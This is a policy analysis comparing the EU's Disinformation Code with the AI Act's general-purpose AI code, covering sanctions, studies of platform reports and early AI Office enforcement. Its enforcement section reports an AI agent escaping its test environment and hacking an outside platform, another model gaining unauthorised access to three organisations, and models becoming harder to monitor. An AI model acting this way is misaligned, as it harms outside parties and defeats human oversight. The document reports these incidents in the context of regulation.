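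Meta confirmed on 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text of the general-purpose AI code appeared, that it would not sign, and it still has not. Yet that January, Meta had cut its commitments under the Disinformation Code less than any of the other three large companies in it. A company's attitude to one code evidently does not reliably predict its attitude to the other.

The European Commission's list has grown to 28 full signatories, plus xAI, and many of the companies on it are small. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it.

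The consequences of an unexplained refusal to join a code appear only in a recital of the DSA, whereas Article 53(4) of the AI Act requires providers who follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidance on signing, the European Commission says non-signatories should report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the code. A company that rejects the code may therefore still have to explain how its own measures compare with it.

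Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models for testing throughout a model's life. The Commission says this is because it will know less about how they comply. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep to the code. It also promised that the AI Office would not necessarily treat a company as having broken its commitments if it had not carried out all of them immediately after signing. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

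*The AI Act's GPAI Code* warned that these incentives could instead discourage companies from signing. A company might expect regulators to pursue signatories that had broken their commitments first, and decide that it was safer not to sign. The article's remedy was general validity, which is no longer available. Questioning non-signatories more closely is a weaker substitute, and it depends on the AI Office having enough staff to ask the questions and examine the answers. The Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

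### One company under both codes

A hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion that runs a very large social network in the EU and develops a general-purpose model with systemic risk would be subject to both the DSA and the AI Act. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of turnover, according to JURIST's *Twitter pulls out of EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023), which for this company is €600 million. The AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for this company is €300 million.

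| The company... | Disinformation Code before July 2025 | Disinformation Code since July 2025 | GPAI Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuses to sign | No legal consequence under the code, though the DSA's own duties apply from August 2023 | Must show that its own measures deal with the risks; an unexplained refusal of an invitation can count against it | Must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information |
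| signs one part | Reports on the measures it chose | Auditors check the measures it chose; it must give reasons for leaving out the rest | Can rely on the chapter it signed, but is treated as a non-signatory for the others |
| signs, then leaves | Notifies the task-force and faces political criticism | Notifies the task-force and must then show that its own measures are enough | Withdraws its signature and must then show compliance by other means |
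| signs, then breaks a promise | Faces public criticism | Risks a negative audit, which can become evidence in a DSA case | Weakens its evidence of compliance and can expect questions from the AI Office |

Suppose the company signs both codes in full and then breaks two promises, one to label misleading posts that fact-checkers have identified and one to evaluate its model for dangerous capabilities. Neither law makes breaking these promises an offence in itself. The Commission could fine the company up to €600 million if it found that the network had failed to take adequate measures against a systemic risk, and the auditor's report would help to show this. It could fine the company up to €300 million if the missing evaluation breached Article 55. The Commission also considers commitments under the GPAI Code when it sets a fine, so a company that had kept most of its promises might pay less.

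If the company expects to neglect a measure, it could instead sign less in the first place. Under the Disinformation Code, it can leave out that measure and explain that it is not relevant to its service, and the auditor then has one fewer promise to check. Under the GPAI Code, it would have to leave out the whole safety and security chapter and explain separately to the AI Office how it meets every duty in Article 55, including those it had no difficulty with.

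## What the disinformation record shows, and whether it carries over to AI

### The 2020 study behind the favourable view

Before July 2025, breaking the Disinformation Code had no legal consequences, and almost all the research on how signatories behaved under it covers that period. Padova and Thess gave the most favourable account, writing that the code had "effectively contributed to tackling disinformation on platforms". They cited the European Commission's *Assessment of the Implementation of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020). That study, which the consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates (VVA) wrote about the code's first year, concluded more mildly that the code had "produced positive results".

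VVA had no measure of whether people were seeing less disinformation. It interviewed signatories, other platforms, regulators, academics and civil society groups, and read the companies' own reports. As evidence of "positive results", the executive summary mainly reports that these groups agreed the code was needed and that the Commission was right to talk to the platforms.

Padova and Thess also left out the study's criticisms, which Commission staff summarised four months later in their own review, *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020). VVA had found no uniform standards for carrying out the commitments and no clear indicators for comparing platforms. It recommended keeping the code but backing it with law, including sanctions and a way for users to seek redress.

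The staff also criticised the signatories for never appointing an outside organisation to review their annual reports, as they had promised to do. Another criticism was that the only penalty for breaking the code was expulsion, which depended on companies being willing to expel one another.

The companies' figures were large but hard to interpret. Facebook acted against more than 600,000 advertisements a month in the EU in March and April 2019, but the rules it applied also covered low-quality content and attempts to get round its systems. It disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of that year, but that figure is worldwide and so is of little use for assessing Europe.

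The staff credited the code with some real changes. Before the 2019 European elections, the main platforms labelled political advertisements and opened searchable archives of them, for the first time in the EU. The archives had gaps and were awkward to search, but outsiders could see that the companies had done something new even though they faced no legal threat of a fine.

### Scoring the platforms' reports

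The strengthened code of 2022 gave researchers much more to check, because it contained specific measures and a common template for what each company had to report on them. Mündges and Park assessed the first reports, 859 pages that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. Two people independently coded each section, scoring each measure 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good) and recording whether any of the required description or data was missing. The lead authors settled disagreements.

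| Company | Measures with missing description | Measures with missing data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Support for researchers scored lowest, at 1.6, followed by support for fact-checkers, at 1.7. Political advertising scored highest, at 2.2, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of those measures, saying they banned such advertising.

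Some answers did not address the question. When asked how it helped users think critically about what they read, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Other answers were hard to believe. TikTok reported fake accounts equal to 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5% for its own platforms.

Mündges and Park tested whether the companies had reported properly, not whether they had kept their promises. A company could do good work and describe it badly, or the reverse. The study also covers only the first round of reports, when everyone was new to the template.

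A later assessment suggests that practice did not solve the problem. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of disinformation researchers set up in 2020, examined the four remaining companies' reports for January to June 2024. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* covers eight commitments on media literacy, research and fact-checking. Its researchers compared the companies' claims with outside sources where they could, and surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries.

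EDMO found partial compliance almost everywhere. Google and TikTok had the more structured programmes, while Microsoft was weak on every commitment, though EDMO noted that its services also carry different risks. Desmarais reported in *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says* that only TikTok received a passing grade for giving researchers access to data, and even its application process drew complaints from researchers that it was opaque.

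EDMO also judged the platforms' efforts to be of very limited effectiveness, but this finding reflects the opinions of the experts it surveyed. Many of them were fact-checkers and researchers whom the code obliges platforms to support, so they knew the subject well but also had a stake in it. EDMO used a different scale from Mündges and Park, so their results cannot be compared to determine whether reporting improved between 2023 and 2024.

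### Advertising on misinformation sites

Under the 2022 code, signatories in the advertising business promised to stop funding disinformation. *Before & After* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos et al., 2025) looked at what companies did rather than what they reported, checking whether ad networks still worked with websites that fact-checkers and other researchers had classed as sources of misinformation.

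Websites publish lists of the companies that may sell their advertising space, and ad networks publish lists of the sellers they have approved. The researchers counted a business relationship only if it appeared on both lists. They checked 461 sites in December 2021, six months before the strengthened code, and again in January 2024.

Google had stopped working with 51% of the misinformation sites it had dealt with before. That figure overstates its success, because Google had dropped 96% of the least-visited fifth of sites and almost none of the most-visited fifth. Microsoft's network worked with more of the popular sites than it had two years earlier. Six of the nine largest networks had cut their relationships by at most 5.4%.

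The researchers then built a program that browsed the sites as an ordinary user would, from the Netherlands, Greece and the United States. It found advertisements on 392 of them. Google served them on 69% of these sites and Microsoft on 9%.

The study has no comparison group of ordinary news sites, and the researchers write that they do not attribute any change to the code. Google might have dropped the small sites anyway, or the networks might have worked with even more of the large ones without the code. The study's design therefore cannot support its conclusion that the code has made no significant impact. It does show that signatories were still funding the sites with the most readers.

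### Activity and impact

To assess whether the code was working, signatories promised in Commitment 41 of the 2022 version to develop "structural indicators" of how far disinformation was spreading, on each platform and across the EU, and to publish the first results within nine months. Mündges and Park reported in 2024 that the working group had missed the deadline and had no workable proposal. The company TrustLab had run a pilot in three countries, measuring how much false content appeared in searches for terms linked to disinformation. However, most people come across such content in personalised feeds rather than by searching.

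EU DisinfoLab's main criticism of the disinformation code, made in July 2026, is that nobody can determine whether it has achieved its aims, because nobody agreed in advance what success or failure would look like. Platforms report how many labels they attached, posts they deleted and accounts they banned, which EU DisinfoLab says measures activity rather than impact. It would instead ask whether the people who spread disinformation have lost reach, revenue or influence.

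EU DisinfoLab has doubted the code from the outset, but Commission staff, who were more sympathetic to it, found the same gap. In a 2020 review, they praised the code as innovative but called the lack of meaningful indicators a "fundamental shortcoming". Of the studies described here, only the one on advertising comes close to measuring impact, because it tracks a source of revenue.

There is little evidence yet on whether legal recognition has helped. The large platforms' first reports since then, covering July to December 2025, appeared on disinfocode.eu in March 2026, but these are again self-reported. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (November 2025) noted that auditors had not yet examined commitments under the code and had no standard method for doing so.

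### The argument from precedent

Critics who present the Disinformation Code as a warning for AI argue, in effect, that it underperformed because its promises were vague, companies reported on themselves and nobody could punish them. On this argument, the GPAI Code has the same weaknesses, so it will underperform too.

The studies support the claim that the code underperformed where it could be tested. Reporting was poor, and advertising money still reached popular misinformation sites. The studies do not show whether the code reduced disinformation, because nobody measured that. The proposed causes of the underperformance also need to be considered separately.

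Vague wording explains less of the disinformation code's weakness than critics tend to assume. The 2018 code had 15 loosely worded commitments. The 2022 version had 128 specific measures, yet the first reports from the four companies that stayed in it were still rated only "adequate" on average. The more precise commitments made it easier for outsiders to see what was missing, but the companies still did not supply it.

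Outside checks may not be enough either. The EU has a separate code on illegal hate speech, which civil society groups have monitored every year. According to Interface, platforms' removal of hate speech during the monitoring periods improved, then levelled off and eventually declined despite these checks.

The lack of sanctions is a more convincing explanation. Twitter submitted a report with many empty sections, and nobody could penalise it under the code. But the other four companies faced no sanctions either and did noticeably better, so a company's willingness also mattered. When legal consequences approached in early 2025, the large platforms cut their commitments by almost a third, and penalties for breaking commitments are of limited use if companies can avoid them by committing to less.

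EU DisinfoLab accepts that self-regulation can work, but doubts that a voluntary code can credibly address problems rooted in platforms' business models, such as their advertising and recommendation systems. If that doubt is justified, the lesson for AI depends on how much safety measures conflict with AI companies' commercial interests. Delaying a profitable model to test it conflicts with those interests. Protecting the model against theft conflicts with them less, because the company would want to do that anyway.

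The GPAI Code shares some of these weaknesses. Its chairs removed the numerical indicators from the third draft, and even a count of completed safety tests would only measure activity. The problem of benchmarks that EU DisinfoLab raised is also harder to solve for AI. Disinformation is common enough to count, but the safety chapter is mostly about rare and severe events, so a year without a disaster would not prove that the safeguards worked. But a regulator with access to a model can test directly whether it will help with a cyberattack, which is not possible with an election.

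The two codes differ most clearly on sanctions. A provider that breaches its duties under the AI Act risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover, whether or not it signed the code. The Disinformation Code had no such law behind it when the platforms wrote the reports that Mündges and Park scored. This difference is the best objection to the argument from precedent, and the Commission's actions under the DSA support it. The Commission could do nothing about Twitter's empty report, but within months of the DSA applying to large platforms, it opened formal proceedings against the company, partly over its handling of information manipulation. In 2024 it opened a case against Meta that also concerned disinformation.

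Since July 2025, however, the Disinformation Code has also rested on binding duties, and the DSA's maximum fine, as a percentage of turnover, is twice the AI Act's maximum for GPAI providers. The GPAI Code's legal backing therefore distinguishes it only from the Disinformation Code as it was when researchers studied it. Interface, which compared the two codes in 2025, thought they faced the same challenge of turning flexible procedures into real accountability.

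Before the Commission can fine a company, it also has to establish that the company neglected a duty, and much of what it knows comes from that company. In 2020, its staff complained that public authorities still relied on platforms' willingness to share data. The AI Office has powers that those authorities lacked, so this argument holds only to the extent that the Office makes weak use of them.

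### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the companies that received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

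They followed a summer of incidents at leading AI companies. An OpenAI agent (a model that can carry out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the GPAI Code in full.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to get their advanced models under control. According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Regnier said the Commission can assess models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Nobody could have made such a threat under the 2018 Disinformation Code.

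In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the two incidents. The Office had first read documents the companies had volunteered and judged them insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is a modest difference from the older code. When platforms left half their answers incomplete in 2023, researchers could publish a low score, but the code gave no authority the power to demand the rest.

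The AI Act may not cover everything that went wrong. Lawyers dispute how far it applies to these cases, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty may be that the Act regulates companies that place models on the EU market, while the OpenAI agent escaped during a test. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. If the Act does not apply to models before release, the code's promises about pre-release conduct would have no more legal force than those of the old Disinformation Code.

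The incidents do not prove that the GPAI Code has failed. Its signatories promised to assess and reduce risks, not to eliminate them, and without the code there might have been more incidents or less disclosure. The companies' actions afterwards are better evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

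These questions are about results as well as procedures, which is closer to what EU DisinfoLab wants than a count of deleted posts, but the companies will still supply the answers.

In an open letter to EU leaders that month, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain (Farrell and Shamir's think tank) made verification one of their main demands. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they warned that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in safety tests.

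The letter's signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with every power it has, from evaluating models to imposing fines and removing models from the market. In late November, the Commission was still gathering information. If the AI Office evaluates a model, it can compare the company's account of that model with its own results. No authority could check the platforms' reports in this way when they reported under the Disinformation Code in 2023.
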